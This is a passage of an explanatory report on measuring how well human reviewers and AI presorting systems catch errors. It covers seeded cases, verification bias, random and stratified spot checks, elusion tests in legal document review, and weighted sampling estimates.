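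Presorting should therefore help reviewers somewhat. In the example, it raises prevalence from 5% among all cases to 22.5% among flagged ones. The experiments described here did not test that change, and most compared much more extreme conditions.

When presorting raises the share of problem cases in the queue, reviewers will probably also raise more false alarms about the ordinary ones. In *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence* (Al-Bazzaz, Janicijevic and Strand, 2024), radiologists read 758 old screening mammograms, half of them with cancer. They caught 81% of the cancers, compared with 61% in the original screening, but correctly cleared only 67% of the healthy women, compared with 98%. The original readers were different people with more information about each woman, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the difference came from the higher share of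 cancers.

The benefit may also be small where targets remain rare after sorting. Wolfe told Diagnostic Imaging (2025) that removing half the cases from a screening programme would raise prevalence from 0.4% to only 0.8%. It remains unclear whether readers would behave as if prevalence had risen much further.

According to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, Wolfe and colleagues tried seven changes to the task, and only one improved the detection of rare targets. That change added short bursts with many targets and feedback on each answer, but it also increased false alarms.

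### Is full review the safest degree?

In the example, having people read everything catches the most only if the catch rate under full review stays above 72%.

Wolfe's figures allow a rough guess at the effect of prevalence alone. Interpolating between them on a logarithmic scale gives a miss rate of about 20% at a prevalence of 5% and about 12% at 22.5%. Full review would then find 400 target cases and selective review 396. The figures come from a laboratory task and may not transfer to tax returns, but they suggest that either kind of review could find more target cases.

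Full review's only advantage is that people also see the 50 target cases that the presorting clears. Reviewers may do worse on these than on the other 450, because people often misjudge the same cases as the AI. Seeing a low AI score could also make them search less carefully. If they caught only 39% of the 50, as Taib's readers did with cancers that the AI had missed, full review would catch about 20 extra cases. Selective review would make up for that if the higher prevalence among flagged cases raised reviewers' catch rate on the 450 target cases among them by a little over four percentage points.

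This comparison counts only the target cases found. Counting false alarms too would favour selective review, because reviewers check 1,550 ordinary cases under it and 9,500 under full review. If they wrongly acted on 5% of the ordinary cases they checked under full review and 10% under selective review, they would raise 475 false alarms under full review and 155 under selective review.

It also doesn't show who is affected by the missed cases. Tired reviewers probably miss cases of many kinds, while a presorting system may miss the same kind every time, as with the self-employed taxpayers in the earlier example. Reviewing the flagged cases carefully cannot help that group, because their cases are not flagged.

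Finally, the calculation assumes that the system's sensitivity is 90%. If it were actually 70%, selective review would find 280 target cases, and full review could match that with a catch rate of only 56%. So full review is not always the most effective arrangement, but it depends much less on the presorting being as good as the office believes.

### Green's case against relying on reviewers

Ben Green's *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* surveys 41 policy documents and identifies two flaws. First, most research on how people work with algorithms suggests that they cannot reliably perform the oversight the policies expect of them. Second, as a result, requiring human oversight makes faulty algorithms look acceptable and lets agencies and vendors shift the blame for errors onto junior staff.

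Green proposes that an agency justify its use of an algorithm in writing, with evidence that the planned form of human oversight works. The public would then have to review and approve the justification before the agency could use the system. He does not recommend leaving decisions to the algorithm alone.

One reply is that reviewers can be useful without being reliable. In the example, they miss 90 target cases, but they also can prevent wrong outcomes in 1,550 ordinary cases. The experiments on false flags suggest that experienced staff can be fairly good at this.

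Studies in which people perform better with AI are also offered as a reply to Green, but they do not really answer his question of whether people notice when the AI is wrong. *Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search* found that radiologists distinguished mammograms showing cancer from healthy ones more accurately with AI support. A radiologist can improve in this way simply by following a system that is usually right.

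Langer, Lazar and Baum (2025), in *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?*, build on Green's work and ask how to demonstrate that oversight is effective. An auditor could use a checklist of items such as whether staff were trained about overtrust. This is cheap, but an organisation could tick every item even if its staff caught no errors. An auditor could instead observe staff at work and measure whether they detect and correct faulty outputs. Such tests need expertise and money, and their results may not apply to another office or a later version of the system. Langer and colleagues suggest combining checklists with these tests.

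Green's criticism is strongest against rules that require only that a person be present, and weaker against an office that has measured what its reviewers catch.

### Seeded cases

The most direct way to measure a catch rate is to place cases with known answers in the queue. Evans and colleagues showed that this can work in a busy hospital. They gave the old mammograms fictitious names and records and kept the results out of the official files. Radiologists learned that a case was a test only when they tried to file a final abnormal report, and none reported recognising one before then. A tax office could do the same with returns it has already audited in full.

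With few seeded cases, the office can estimate the catch rate only roughly. If reviewers catch 40 of 50 seeded target cases, the estimate is 80%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 67% to 89%, so the office could not rule out a catch rate below 72%. Adding many more seeded cases would make target cases more common and might change the behaviour the office wants to measure.

The choice of seeded cases also affects the measured miss rate. In *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, a paper on software security, Ghanem (2026) proposes dividing a reviewer's miss rate on the system's own errors by the miss rate on errors planted independently. If reviewers miss 25% of the system's errors and 10% of the planted ones, the ratio is 2.5, and a test using only planted errors would greatly understate how often they miss the system's errors. Seeded cases should therefore include some that the system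 itself got wrong.

Seeding is also more useful for measuring reviewers than for improving them. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that inserting test cases did not improve sensitivity over having two people screen each case. Seeded cases in the flagged queue provide no information about the cases the AI passed.

### A judgement before the AI output

An office can ask reviewers to record their own judgement before they see the AI output, which may improve their work as well as measure it. In an experiment by Kunar, volunteers who searched a mammogram before seeing the software's marks missed fewer cancers than when the marks appeared immediately, without raising more false alarms. Making the marks optional worked less well, because volunteers asked for them in only 34% of trials.

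People may make a less careful first judgement when they expect help from an AI afterwards than when no AI is available. Kunar cites eye-tracking research by Du-Crow and colleagues, in which people examined less of the image on their first search when they expected the software to help afterwards.

Without the right answers, an office can tell from its records how often the AI output changes someone's mind, but not whether the change was an improvement. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, experts switched to the AI's side of the 25% threshold 67 times. Of those switches, 29 corrected an error and 38 introduced one.

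If reviewers know that presorting has left only flagged cases in their queue, they know part of the AI output before opening a file, even when the score is hidden. To avoid this, the office would have to mix in some passed cases without labelling them.

### Review time and override rate

Review time is easy to record, and an extremely short time can show that nobody read the file. Longer times are harder to interpret. Beck and colleagues found that people spent an average of 54 seconds on wrong suggestions and 55 on correct ones. The average time was the same whether people's own answers were right or wrong. However, their statistical model associated more time with better accuracy, so the evidence is mixed.

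Time also depends on what the system displays. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*, a news report on the study by Taib and colleagues, gives median reading times of 25 seconds for mammograms without AI marks and 34 seconds for those with four or more. In the study by Al-Bazzaz and colleagues, AI support cut the average time for a double reading from 21 to 13 seconds. The shorter time alone would not have shown that accuracy also changed. With AI support, the radiologists found 284 cancers instead of 307 but correctly cleared 326 healthy women instead of 255.

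The override rate, the share of AI outputs that reviewers change, means little without the AI's error rate. In the lung pathology trial, the AI was wrong in 2.3% of assisted observations, so even perfect reviewers would have overridden very few outputs. In the 10,000-case example, 1,550 of the 2,000 flagged cases are ordinary. If a flag means "target case", 77.5% of the flags are wrong, and reviewers who rarely override them make many mistakes.

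An override rate that matches the share of wrong flags doesn't prove that reviewers judged well either. Suppose the reviewers in the example correctly clear 1,460 of the ordinary cases, leave the other 90 flagged, and wrongly clear 90 target cases. They have overridden 1,550 flags, exactly the number that were wrong, but they have made 180 mistakes. Beck and colleagues avoid this problem by counting wrongly rejected suggestions and wrongly accepted ones separately, which requires cases with known answers.

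The AI's error rate must also come from an independent check, such as a second reviewer who works without the AI output. If the office calculates it from its reviewers' overrides, it will match the override rate however badly the reviewers perform.

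## What random spot checks show about the cases nobody reviewed

Even careful measurement of its reviewers gives an office no information about the 8,000 cases the system passed. Suppose the office in the example estimates the presorting's sensitivity from its own records. Reviewers found 360 target cases, all of which the system had flagged, because reviewers checked only flagged cases. The estimated sensitivity is therefore 100%. The estimate would be the same if the system flagged only half of all target cases, even with another ten years of records.

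### Verification bias

Medical researchers call this error verification bias. It arises when most patients with a positive test result go on to a definitive examination, such as a biopsy, and most patients with a negative result do not. Cronin and Vickers (2008), in *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate*, illustrate it with an imaginary cancer screening programme for 500 people:

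| Scan result | Patients | Biopsied | Cancers found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abnormal | 100 | 75 | 50 |
| Normal | 400 | 40 | 5 |

Anyone who counts only the biopsied patients will conclude that the scan picked up 50 of 55 cancers, a sensitivity of 91%. But three quarters of the patients with abnormal scans had a biopsy and only a tenth of those with normal scans did, so most of the missed cancers never entered the count. The statisticians Begg and Greenes proposed a correction, which takes the cancer rate among the biopsied patients in each row and applies it to everyone in that row:

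abnormal scans: 100 × 50/75 ≈ 67 cancers

normal scans: 400 × 5/40 = 50 cancers

corrected sensitivity = 67 / (67 + 50) ≈ 57%.

The correction assumes that only the scan result influenced who had a biopsy. If the 40 patients with normal scans asked for a biopsy because they had symptoms, cancer was probably more common among them than among the other 360, and the corrected figure is too low. Choosing the 40 at random would remove this doubt, because they would differ from the rest only by chance. A random spot check of passed cases works the same way. Without one, an office has no data for the second row and cannot make the correction.

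Researchers have often overlooked the problem. *Bayesian Methods for Medical Test Accuracy* cites a review that found that 26% of 145 studies from 1976 to 1980 had verification bias their authors had not recognised.

The corrected sensitivity is also unstable when the check finds few misses. If the 40 biopsies in the example had found two cancers instead of five, it would have been 77%, and with one cancer, 87%. Cronin and Vickers found the same problem in published research. A 2004 study of a test for cervical cancer reported a corrected sensitivity of 100%, based on 435 participants, of whom 122 had the definitive examination. One missed case would have lowered that to 70%. By contrast, a study of heart scans in 14,273 patients found 32 missed cases, and its corrected sensitivity of 65% would have changed by only about three percentage points if the count had been 25 or 40.

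### Selective labels

Computer scientists face a related difficulty, the selective labels problem, when they train or test an algorithm on the results of past human decisions. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) lists Lakkaraju and colleagues (2017) among those who have studied it. *Robust Design and Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms under Unobserved Confounding* (2022) explains the usual example, bail, in which researchers can see whether a defendant failed to appear in court only if a judge released that person. The judge may have noticed things that are not in the data, so released defendants may differ from detained ones whose files look identical.

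Presorting by a fixed threshold avoids the second difficulty, because the system selects cases only on recorded data, but it makes the first one worse. According to *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018), methods that correct for selection commonly assume that every individual had some chance of entering the sample. A judge might release one of two similar defendants, but a return that scores 0.12 against a threshold of 0.30 never reaches an officer, so the flagged returns can't be reweighted to represent it. If the office randomly spot-checks 2% of passed returns, each has a 2% chance of being read, and the assumption holds.

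Random spot checks work only if a closer look can reveal the right answer. A tax inspector can often find it by asking for receipts. A recruiter who reads a sample of rejected applications can say which ones deserved an interview, but nobody will know how those applicants would have performed unless the employer hires some of them. Without those hires, the spot check compares the system only with the recruiter's judgement, which may share the system's faults.

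### What a clean sample can hide

With a random sample, the office can estimate its misses by simple scaling:

estimated misses = passed cases × (misses found / cases checked).

If a random spot check of 800 of the 8,000 passed cases finds 5 misses, the estimated total is 50. Calculating sensitivity also requires the number of target cases among the flagged ones. Reviewers found 360, and if tests with seeded cases put their catch rate at 80%, the true number is about 450. Sensitivity is then 450 out of 500, or 90%.

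Few offices would want to check 800 passed cases on top of the 2,000 flagged ones. Suppose this one checks 2%, or 160 cases. On average, such a sample contains one of the 50 misses. Each miss has a 98% chance of staying outside it, so the chance that all 50 do is about

0.98⁵⁰ ≈ 0.36.

More than one time in three, then, the spot check finds nothing wrong even though the system misses a tenth of all target cases.

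What can the office conclude from a clean sample? If the miss rate among passed cases is p, the chance that n random cases contain no miss is (1 − p)ⁿ. By convention, the office can rule out any value of p that would make a clean sample less than 5% likely. Setting (1 − p)ⁿ equal to 0.05 and solving gives approximately

p = 3 / n.

Hanley and Lippman-Hand set out this "rule of three" in a 1983 paper on how to interpret a count of zero, and *Missing data as data* restates it as a 95% confidence interval from 0 to 3/n. For 160 sampled cases with no misses, the upper limit is 3/160, or about 1.9%. At that rate, the 8,000 passed cases would include 150 misses, so a 2% sample with no misses is compatible with a system that catches only 450 of 600 target cases, a sensitivity of 75%.

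To show from a sample with no misses that sensitivity is at least 90%, the office would have to check 480 cases. But if sensitivity is exactly 90%, a sample of that size would contain no misses only about one time in twenty. An office that wants a useful estimate should make the sample large enough that it can expect to find several misses.

Even then the estimate is rough. When a sample of 800 contains 5 misses, the exact 95% interval for the miss rate runs from about 0.2% to 1.5%. (An "exact" interval uses the binomial distribution directly, because the bell-curve approximation works badly for such small counts.) The office may have anywhere from 16 to 116 misses, which would put the system's sensitivity between 97% and 80%.

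### When the checker misses things too

These calculations assume that the person checking the sample recognises every target case in it. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide to studying the side effects of treatments, warns that finding no side effects means little unless you know how thoroughly the researchers looked for them.

*Verifying Elimination Programs with a Special Emphasis on Cysticercosis Endpoints*, a paper on how to confirm that a parasitic disease has disappeared from a region, gives a formula for samples checked with an imperfect test. For a sample of N people and a prevalence of p, the expected number of positive results is

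N × p × b + N × (1 − p) × a,

where b is the share of infected people whom the test detects and a is the share of healthy people whom it wrongly reports as infected. In a spot check, b is the checker's catch rate and a is the rate of false alarms.

A checker who catches 80% of errors and raises no false alarms in effect examines only 128 of the 160 cases. The chance of finding nothing rises from 36% to 45%, and the upper limit after a clean sample rises from 1.9% to 3/128, or 2.3%. The last row of the table uses a catch rate of 39%, the median for radiologists in the study by Taib and colleagues when the AI system had missed a cancer.

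| Checker's catch rate | Upper limit on the miss rate after 160 clean cases | Misses that could be present | Sensitivity could be as low as |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1.9% | 150 | 75% |
| 80% | 2.3% | 188 | 71% |
| 39% | 4.8% | 385 | 54% |

Those radiologists could see the AI output, so their figure may be too pessimistic for a checker who works without it. But the catch rate will probably be lower in a spot check than in the flagged queue. Target cases are far rarer among passed cases (0.6% against 22.5% in the example), and people miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. The cases the system missed are also likely to be difficult. An office should therefore measure the spot-check catch rate separately, by placing seeded cases in the sample.

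False alarms raise the estimate instead, and when target cases are rare, their effect can be larger. Suppose the checker catches 80% of target cases and wrongly reports 1% of ordinary cases as targets. A sample of 800 contains about 5 target cases, of which the checker catches 4, and 795 ordinary cases, of which the checker reports 8. The office would count 12 misses and report a miss rate of 1.5%, more than twice the true rate. A second person should therefore confirm each apparent miss before the office includes it in the estimate, which takes little work because there are so few.

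### Why the number matters more than the percentage

A 2% spot check measures the miss rate much more precisely in a large office than in a small one. An office with 500 passed cases would read 10 of them. Even if all 10 were fine, its miss rate could be as high as 26%. A national authority with 800,000 passed cases would read 16,000. At the miss rate in the example, it would find about 100 misses and could estimate the true rate at between 0.5% and 0.8%.

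A random sample of 800 gives nearly the same interval for the miss rate whether it comes from 8,000 passed cases or 800,000. The chance that a randomly drawn case is a miss depends on the miss rate, and the size of the pile barely matters unless the sample is a large part of it. To assess a random quota, such as the one in German tax law, one therefore needs to know how many cases it yields.

When target cases are rare, even a sample that seems large can be too small. Ahmadia, Reff and colleagues (2026) explain in *Artificial Intelligence in Document Review* that a sample must contain about 385 relevant documents to estimate, within five percentage points, the share of relevant documents that a review found. Lawyers commonly believe that about 385 documents in total are enough. In a large collection where 5% of documents are relevant, the sample would need about 7,700.

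An office can build a larger sample by combining checks from several months, provided that the system and the kinds of cases stay the same. If it checks 160 passed cases a month, it has a sample of 800 after five months.

### Small groups and changed systems

Presorting errors often cluster, as they did among the self-employed taxpayers in the earlier example. A simple random sample still gives a sound estimate of the overall miss rate, because the office draws each case separately and every passed case has the same chance of selection. The estimate could be badly wrong if the office instead read all the cases from one day or one branch, since a fault might be much more or less common in those cases than in the rest.

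But a sound overall estimate can hide a serious fault in a small group. Suppose 100 of the 8,000 passed returns report a foreign pension, and the software misreads the currency, so that 40 of the 50 misses are in this group. The group's miss rate is 40%, while the overall rate is still 0.625%. A random sample of 160 contains two of these returns on average, and about one time in eight it contains none. A checker who found one error could not tell that it belonged to a pattern.

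Stratified sampling deals with this by dividing the passed cases into groups, called strata, and drawing a separate random sample from each. With the same 160 checks, the office could read 30 foreign-pension returns and 130 of the other 7,900. It would expect to find 12 errors among the 30 and would probably find none among the 130. Twelve errors would be enough to show a problem in the foreign-pension group, although the interval for its error rate would still run from 23% to 59%.

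To estimate the total, the office has to scale up each stratum separately:

100 × 12/30 + 7,900 × 0/130 = 40 misses.

If it forgot to do so and just divided 12 errors by 160 checks, it would estimate a miss rate of 7.5%, or 600 misses. Stratifying also raises the upper limit on the miss rate among the other returns to 2.3%, because that limit rests on 130 clean checks instead of 160.

The office can stratify only by groups it has thought of, but drawing a few cases from the whole pile gives some protection against missing the others. Sensible ways to group cases are by type, document language, arrival channel and score. Cases just below the threshold are likely to include the most misses, but the lowest scores also need some checks because confident errors are there. Ahmadia and colleagues consider simple random sampling sufficient for most legal reviews and would stratify only where there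 is a specific reason to think that groups differ. The total matters most in a legal dispute, but a public authority that must treat different groups of people fairly has a stronger reason to stratify.

Spot-check results also apply only to the version of the system that sorted those cases. Ahmadia and colleagues advise new tests when a language model or its instructions change, or when the documents change substantially. Yorke's experiment suggests why, since changing only the prompt nearly emptied the review queue. If the office checks 160 cases a month and its supplier updates the model every month, it can never pool its samples, so its upper limit will never fall below 1.9%, even if every sample is clean.

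### The elusion test in legal document review

Lawyers have argued over such samples in court for more than a decade. In an American lawsuit, each side can demand relevant documents from the other, and a large company may have to search millions of emails. Lawyers call a document that fits the demand "responsive". In technology-assisted review, software scores every document and people read those with the highest scores. In the most common version, the software is continually retrained on their decisions, and they stop reading when few responsive documents still turn up. The passed cases here are the documents nobody reads, which lawyers call the null set or discard pile.

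In an elusion test, the party handing over the documents draws a random sample from the discard pile and has people read it. The share of responsive documents in the sample, called elusion, is an estimate of the miss rate among passed cases. The party then estimates recall, the share of all responsive documents that its review found:

recall = responsive documents found / (responsive documents found + estimated responsive documents in the discard pile).

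Lawyers need random spot checks because their impressions of how much they have found are unreliable. Ahmadia and colleagues recount an experiment that Blair and Maron published in 1985, in which experienced lawyers believed their keyword searches had found at least 75% of the relevant documents but had actually found about 20%. A Delaware court filing published by CounselStack (2025) describes a more extreme case, in which statistical sampling showed that a company had handed over less than 4% of its responsive documents and that both sides' search terms had worked about as well as picking documents at random.

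An elusion test also takes less work than sampling the whole collection when few documents are responsive. *There Is No One Size Fits All Sample Size*, an article from ACEDS, a professional association for this field, adds that practitioners find the result easier to interpret. But when target cases are rare, elusion, like any miss rate, can be low even if many of them were missed. In one example from Ahmadia and colleagues, elusion is 5% but recall is only 55%.

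In their second example, a sample of 1,500 documents from a discard pile of 491,500 contains 10 responsive ones, an elusion of 0.67%. If the whole collection contains 10,000 responsive documents, recall is about 67%, with an interval from 41% to 83%. The true uncertainty is greater, because the calculation treats the figure of 10,000 as known, though it also comes from a sample.

### What courts have accepted

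In *Vetting and Validation of AI-Enabled Tools* (2020), Grossman and Cormack wrote that courts in the United States, Ireland, the United Kingdom and Australia had approved technology-assisted review, but that no organisation had yet set standards for testing its results. American judges have instead ruled on individual proposals.

Gilbert (2018), a federal magistrate judge in Illinois, issued an order in *In re Broiler Chicken Antitrust Litigation* with Maura Grossman, whom the court had appointed to oversee document disputes. Later cases often return to this order. It goes beyond an elusion test by requiring random samples from three groups: 500 documents that reviewers marked responsive, 500 that they marked non-responsive, and 2,000 that nobody read. A lawyer who knows the case reads all 3,000 mixed together, without knowing which group each came from. The parties then scale each sample's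 results up to its full group and calculate recall.

Under the order, a recall of roughly 70% to 80% is consistent with an adequate review but isn't enough to establish that the review was adequate. The parties must also consider whether the missed documents are important or just repeat what the other side already has. The order applies the same test to reviews in which people read every document, using a sample of 2,500 documents marked non-responsive.

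In a lawsuit against the health insurer Cigna, the parties agreed on a smaller version, set out in the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California's *[Proposed] Stipulated Order Regarding Use of Technology Assisted Review* (2025). It calls for a sample of 1,750 documents, including 1,000 from the unread pile, and requires exact binomial intervals for that pile. An estimated recall of 75% creates a presumption that the review was reasonable, which the other side must rebut. Because the presumption depends on the point estimate, a review could qualify even if the interval extended well below 75%.

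Under standards like these, lawyers may miss a quarter of the responsive documents. Civil procedure requires a reasonable search in proportion to the dispute, so Ahmadia and colleagues reject any fixed recall target. A hospital can use the same method to measure how many cancers it misses, but it has to set its own limit, because it could hardly defend missing a quarter of them by citing these cases.

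### The dispute over elusion

A low elusion rate can leave the number of missed documents very uncertain, as the patent dispute Deal Genius v. O2COOL shows. According to eDiscovery Today's *Elusion Testing* (2023), Deal Genius sampled 2,397 of 590,706 unread documents and found two responsive ones. That elusion rate of 0.08% implies about 490 missed documents, with an exact interval from about 60 to 1,800. O2COOL then asked for one more search term. Ahmadia and colleagues report that the results of running it on the unread documents cast doubt on the elusion test's reliability.

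A more basic objection is that an elusion test covers only one of the two places where a review loses documents. Reviewers may also read a responsive document and mark it non-responsive, and the discard pile contains no trace of that mistake. ACEDS's *The Elusion Illusion and the AI Revolution*, by the consultant Douglas Forrest, illustrates this with an invented collection of five million documents:

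| | Marked responsive | Marked non-responsive | Never read |
|---|---|---|---|
| Documents | 250,000 | 750,000 | 4,000,000 |
| Sampled | 500 | 500 | 2,000 |
| Responsive in the sample | 450 | 200 | 40 |
| Estimated responsive in total | 225,000 | 300,000 | 80,000 |

Recall appears to be 76% (250,000 out of 330,000) with the elusion sample alone, but it is 37% (225,000 out of 605,000) with all three samples. The example assumes very poor reviewers, who recognise only 43% of the responsive documents they read, but such reviewers are possible. Ahmadia and colleagues cite a 2011 study by Grossman and Cormack in which human assessors missed 20% to 75% of relevant documents.

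The same gap appears in the 10,000-case example. An office that relied on an elusion test would add the 360 target cases its reviewers found to the 50 among the unreviewed cases, divide 360 by that total, and report that it had found 88%. The true figure is 72%, because reviewers wrongly cleared another 90. To detect those errors, the office would have to sample the cases that reviewers cleared. If reviewers raised no false alarms, they cleared 1,640 cases, and a random sample of 200 would contain about 11 target cases.

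Real reviews show large differences too. Forrest reports a 2024 study in which O'Halloran, Grossman and colleagues tested both methods on 169,000 documents from a real case. In five comparisons, the elusion-based estimates of recall were between 16 and 36 percentage points higher than the estimates from samples of all groups. In the comparison with the largest gap, the estimates were 91% and 55%. He also quotes a June 2026 study by the law firm Redgrave, in which an elusion sample contained no responsive documents, so the software reported a recall of 100%. An expert who read a random sample of the entire collection, without seeing the earlier decisions, put the same review's recall at 64%. Redgrave attributes the difference to responsive documents that contract reviewers had wrongly rejected. The software was also retrained on these rejections, so the mistakes could affect which documents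 it ranked highly next.

Judges have begun to side with the critics. According to Forrest, the court in a group of lawsuits against Uber refused to let the company rely on an elusion sample alone. In litigation over insulin prices, Express Scripts wanted to exclude from its test any documents that had gone through quality control. eDiscovery Today's *Informal Discovery Dispute as to TAR Implementation Resolved by Court* (2025) reports that the judge ordered samples from the full collection, citing a risk of "opaque and potentially unreliable" results. The judge accepted the company's target of at least 70% recall as reasonable at that stage.

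The experts in this dispute have interests in it. Forrest advises plaintiffs, who benefit from stricter tests, and Grossman helped design the protocol that her own study favours. *Artificial Intelligence in Document Review* has five authors, three of whom work at Relativity, whose software produced the elusion-based estimates that Forrest criticises. Yet the paper also recommends a final random sample from the entire collection for most cases. The experts still disagree, mostly about when an elusion test is enough on its own. An elusion test is a good test of the sorting, which is often what an office that uses spot checks wants to know, but it does not measure the sorting and the reviewers together.

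### Sampling what a language model has discarded

Lawyers now also use large language models for this work. The model follows written instructions describing what counts as responsive, instead of learning from thousands of human decisions. Ahmadia and colleagues recommend refining the instructions on a small set of documents and then testing them on a fresh random sample of about 1,000 before the model processes the full collection. Whoever writes the instructions should not see the test documents. After the review, people should usually sample the results again, because the collection may have grown or reviewers may have changed some of the model's decisions.

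If 5% of the documents are responsive, a sample of 1,000 contains about 50 of them. A model that finds 45 of them has an estimated sensitivity of 90%, with an interval from 78% to 97%. Language models can write a reason for each decision. Ahmadia and colleagues think these reasons help to spot problems but can't replace sampling, because a stated reason may not reflect how the model reached its answer and may make reviewers trust the model too much.

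Researchers who use language models to select studies for literature reviews have adopted similar checks. *LLM-Based Test Oracles* (2026), a review of software testing research, used a model to screen 2,245 records, of which it kept 178 and excluded 2,067. Two people independently screened all the kept records and a stratified random sample of 207 excluded ones. They found one wrongly excluded record among the 207, a miss rate of 0.48% with an exact confidence interval from 0.01% to 2.66%.

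The review also reports that the model's recall was 99.1%, because it missed only one relevant record in the set that people checked. But that set contained every record the model had kept and only a tenth of those it had excluded, an imbalance that produces verification bias. The review didn't scale the sample up to all 2,067 exclusions, which would have given an estimate of about ten misses. A recall of 99.1% with one miss implies that the model correctly kept about 110 relevant records, so its recall was probably closer to 92%. At the upper end of the interval, there would be 55 misses and recall would be about 67%.

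Some teams run a second model over the discarded cases instead of drawing a random sample. In *Evaluating human and LLM screening workflows in a conceptually complex scoping review* (2026), 209 records failed all four selection procedures, so nobody retrieved their full texts. A later run with GPT-5.4, an OpenAI model, kept 13 of them. When the researchers reread those 13 titles and abstracts, 11 were clearly irrelevant and 2 would have justified a look at the full text. This showed that the discarded records could include relevant ones, but it gave no estimate of how many, because the researchers reread only the records the model had chosen, rather than a random sample, and left the other 196 unchecked.

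## What makes a spot check informed

The sample-size calculations assumed a catch rate for the checker, but that rate depends largely on how much information and time the office gives the checker. A checker who sees only a one-line result and has thirty seconds to confirm it will rarely find an error, however the office drew the sample.

### What the checker needs

The checker needs the original file, because a summary written by the AI system can repeat the mistake behind its decision. In the earlier example, the software misread the currency of foreign pensions, so its summary would state the wrong amount as fact. Only the pension statement would reveal the error.

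The checker also needs a written standard for what counts as an error. If one checker counts every wrong figure and another counts only those that change the tax due, they will report different miss rates for the same returns. The office has to apply the same standard to flagged cases, or its estimate of sensitivity will mix two kinds of target case.

Time is the easiest condition for an office to cut. Doing 160 checks takes about 53 hours at 20 minutes each, but just over five hours at two minutes each.

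Checkers also benefit from knowing how the system tends to fail, for example on scanned attachments. But a list of known faults can narrow what a checker looks for, much as boxes on a mammogram drew attention away from cancers outside them. A checker could therefore read the file first and consult the list afterwards.

Finally, the checker needs authority to reopen the case. Otherwise the error is recorded in the statistics, but the taxpayer's assessment stays wrong. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, includes several of these conditions in its AI audit toolkit. On its *Human review* page, the ICO expects reviewers to have the knowledge, experience, authority and independence to challenge decisions. It also asks for training, a manageable caseload and a way for reviewers to influence senior managers.

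### Checking for plausibility or deciding afresh

Suppose the software passes a tax return and calculates a refund of 640 euros. One checker looks at the result and asks whether it is plausible. Another works out the refund from the documents and only then compares the two figures. The first checker will catch a mistaken refund of 64,000 euros but probably won't notice if the 640 euros should have been 410.

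Ghanem gives a formula that helps to explain the difference. The share of cases in which the system makes an error and the checker misses it is

average system error rate × average checker miss rate + covariance.

The covariance is positive if the checker tends to fail on the same cases as the system. For example, suppose 250 of the 500 target cases are easy and 250 are hard, and the system misses 5 easy ones and 45 hard ones. A checker who misses 10% of easy cases and 50% of hard ones would overlook about 23 of the system's 50 misses, because most of those are hard. Applying her average miss rate of 30% to all 50 would give only 15.

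Ghanem points out that a checker who reads the system's verdict first is no longer independent of it. Deciding before seeing the verdict removes this source of shared error, but some cases are still hard for both the checker and the system.

Deciding a case afresh takes longer than checking whether the AI's result is plausible, so the office can check fewer cases. If a plausibility check takes 5 minutes and catches 40% of errors, while a fresh decision takes 20 minutes and catches 80%, plausibility checks will find twice as many errors per hour. But plausibility checks only find errors that look odd, however many are done, so they are a poor basis for estimating the miss rate.

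*Governance by Evidence* (2025) describes an audit in which the reviewer came closer to deciding each case afresh. An AI pipeline had classified the variables in 19,405 research papers by whether the law regulates their use. A human reviewer audited a sample of 1,000 papers, seeing the source text, the variable's name and the relevant legal passages, but not the AI's labels or reasons. After the audit, the researchers scaled one of the AI's main counts down to about 42% of its original value. They did not test whether a reviewer who saw the AI's reasons would have found fewer errors.

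### Random and targeted checks

Reviewers can estimate how many errors the system lets through by checking cases at random. They can also target cases where someone suspects errors, perhaps because of a complaint, an unusual pattern or an earlier fault. Targeted checks usually find more errors for the same effort, but on their own they can't show how common errors are.

Suppose an inspector picks 200 suspicious-looking returns from the 8,000 that the AI passed and finds 6 errors. Scaling this 3% up to 240 misses would be unreliable, because the inspector chose returns that looked suspicious. The other 7,800 probably have a lower error rate, but it could be higher if the most common fault is one that nobody suspects. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) makes the general point that, without random sampling, the checked cases only set outer limits on the number of errors, which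 here could be anywhere from 6 to 7,806.

An office can combine the two kinds of check if it selects cases by chance but gives suspicious ones a higher chance. It then counts each error in inverse proportion to the chance of finding that case in the sample:

estimated misses = sum of 1 / (probability of selection) over all misses found.

This is inverse-probability weighting, which Horvitz and Thompson set out in 1952. In the following example, the office suspects a problem with rental income.

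| Passed returns | Number | Chance of a check | Checked | Misses found | Each counts as | Estimated misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| With rental income | 1,000 | 20% | 200 | 6 | 5 | 30 |
| All others | 7,000 | 5% | 350 | 1 | 20 | 20 |
| Total | 8,000 | | 550 | 7 | | 50 |

If the office ignored the weights and scaled up 7 errors in 550 checks, it would estimate 102 misses, about twice as many as with the weights. *Don't Match the Noise* (2026) warns of the same mistake in correcting measurement errors with an audit sample, where treating an uneven sample as uniform can make the correction too large or too small.

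The method needs a selection probability for every case, and *Robust-by-Design Distributional Learning from Contaminated Samples* (2026) states that each probability must be above zero and known from the design of the sample. An inspector who picks tax returns on a hunch meets neither requirement, because nobody can say afterwards how likely she was to pick an ordinary-looking return, and some returns had no chance of being picked.

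Very small chances of being checked also make the estimate unstable. One more error among the other returns would raise the total from 50 to 70, and if their chance of a check had been 1%, each error would have added 100. A common remedy, called Hájek weighting, divides the weighted number of misses by the total weight of all the cases checked, but the estimate is then no longer guaranteed to be right on average.

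The AI's own confidence can help set the probabilities. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* uses it only to form the groups for a stratified sample. If the confidence scores are poor, the estimate loses precision but doesn't become biased.

The office can also change the probabilities as it learns. *Not All Mislabels Are Equal* (2026) proves that a weighted estimate stays unbiased when earlier findings determine the chances for the next draw, provided the auditor fixes those chances before drawing. An office that finds two rental errors in the first week can check more rental returns in the second, as long as it records the new probabilities.

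### What should follow a finding

At the miss rate in the example, the office should expect about one error in a random sample of 160, so finding one does not mean that the system has deteriorated. But someone still has to correct the case and find out why the system passed it.

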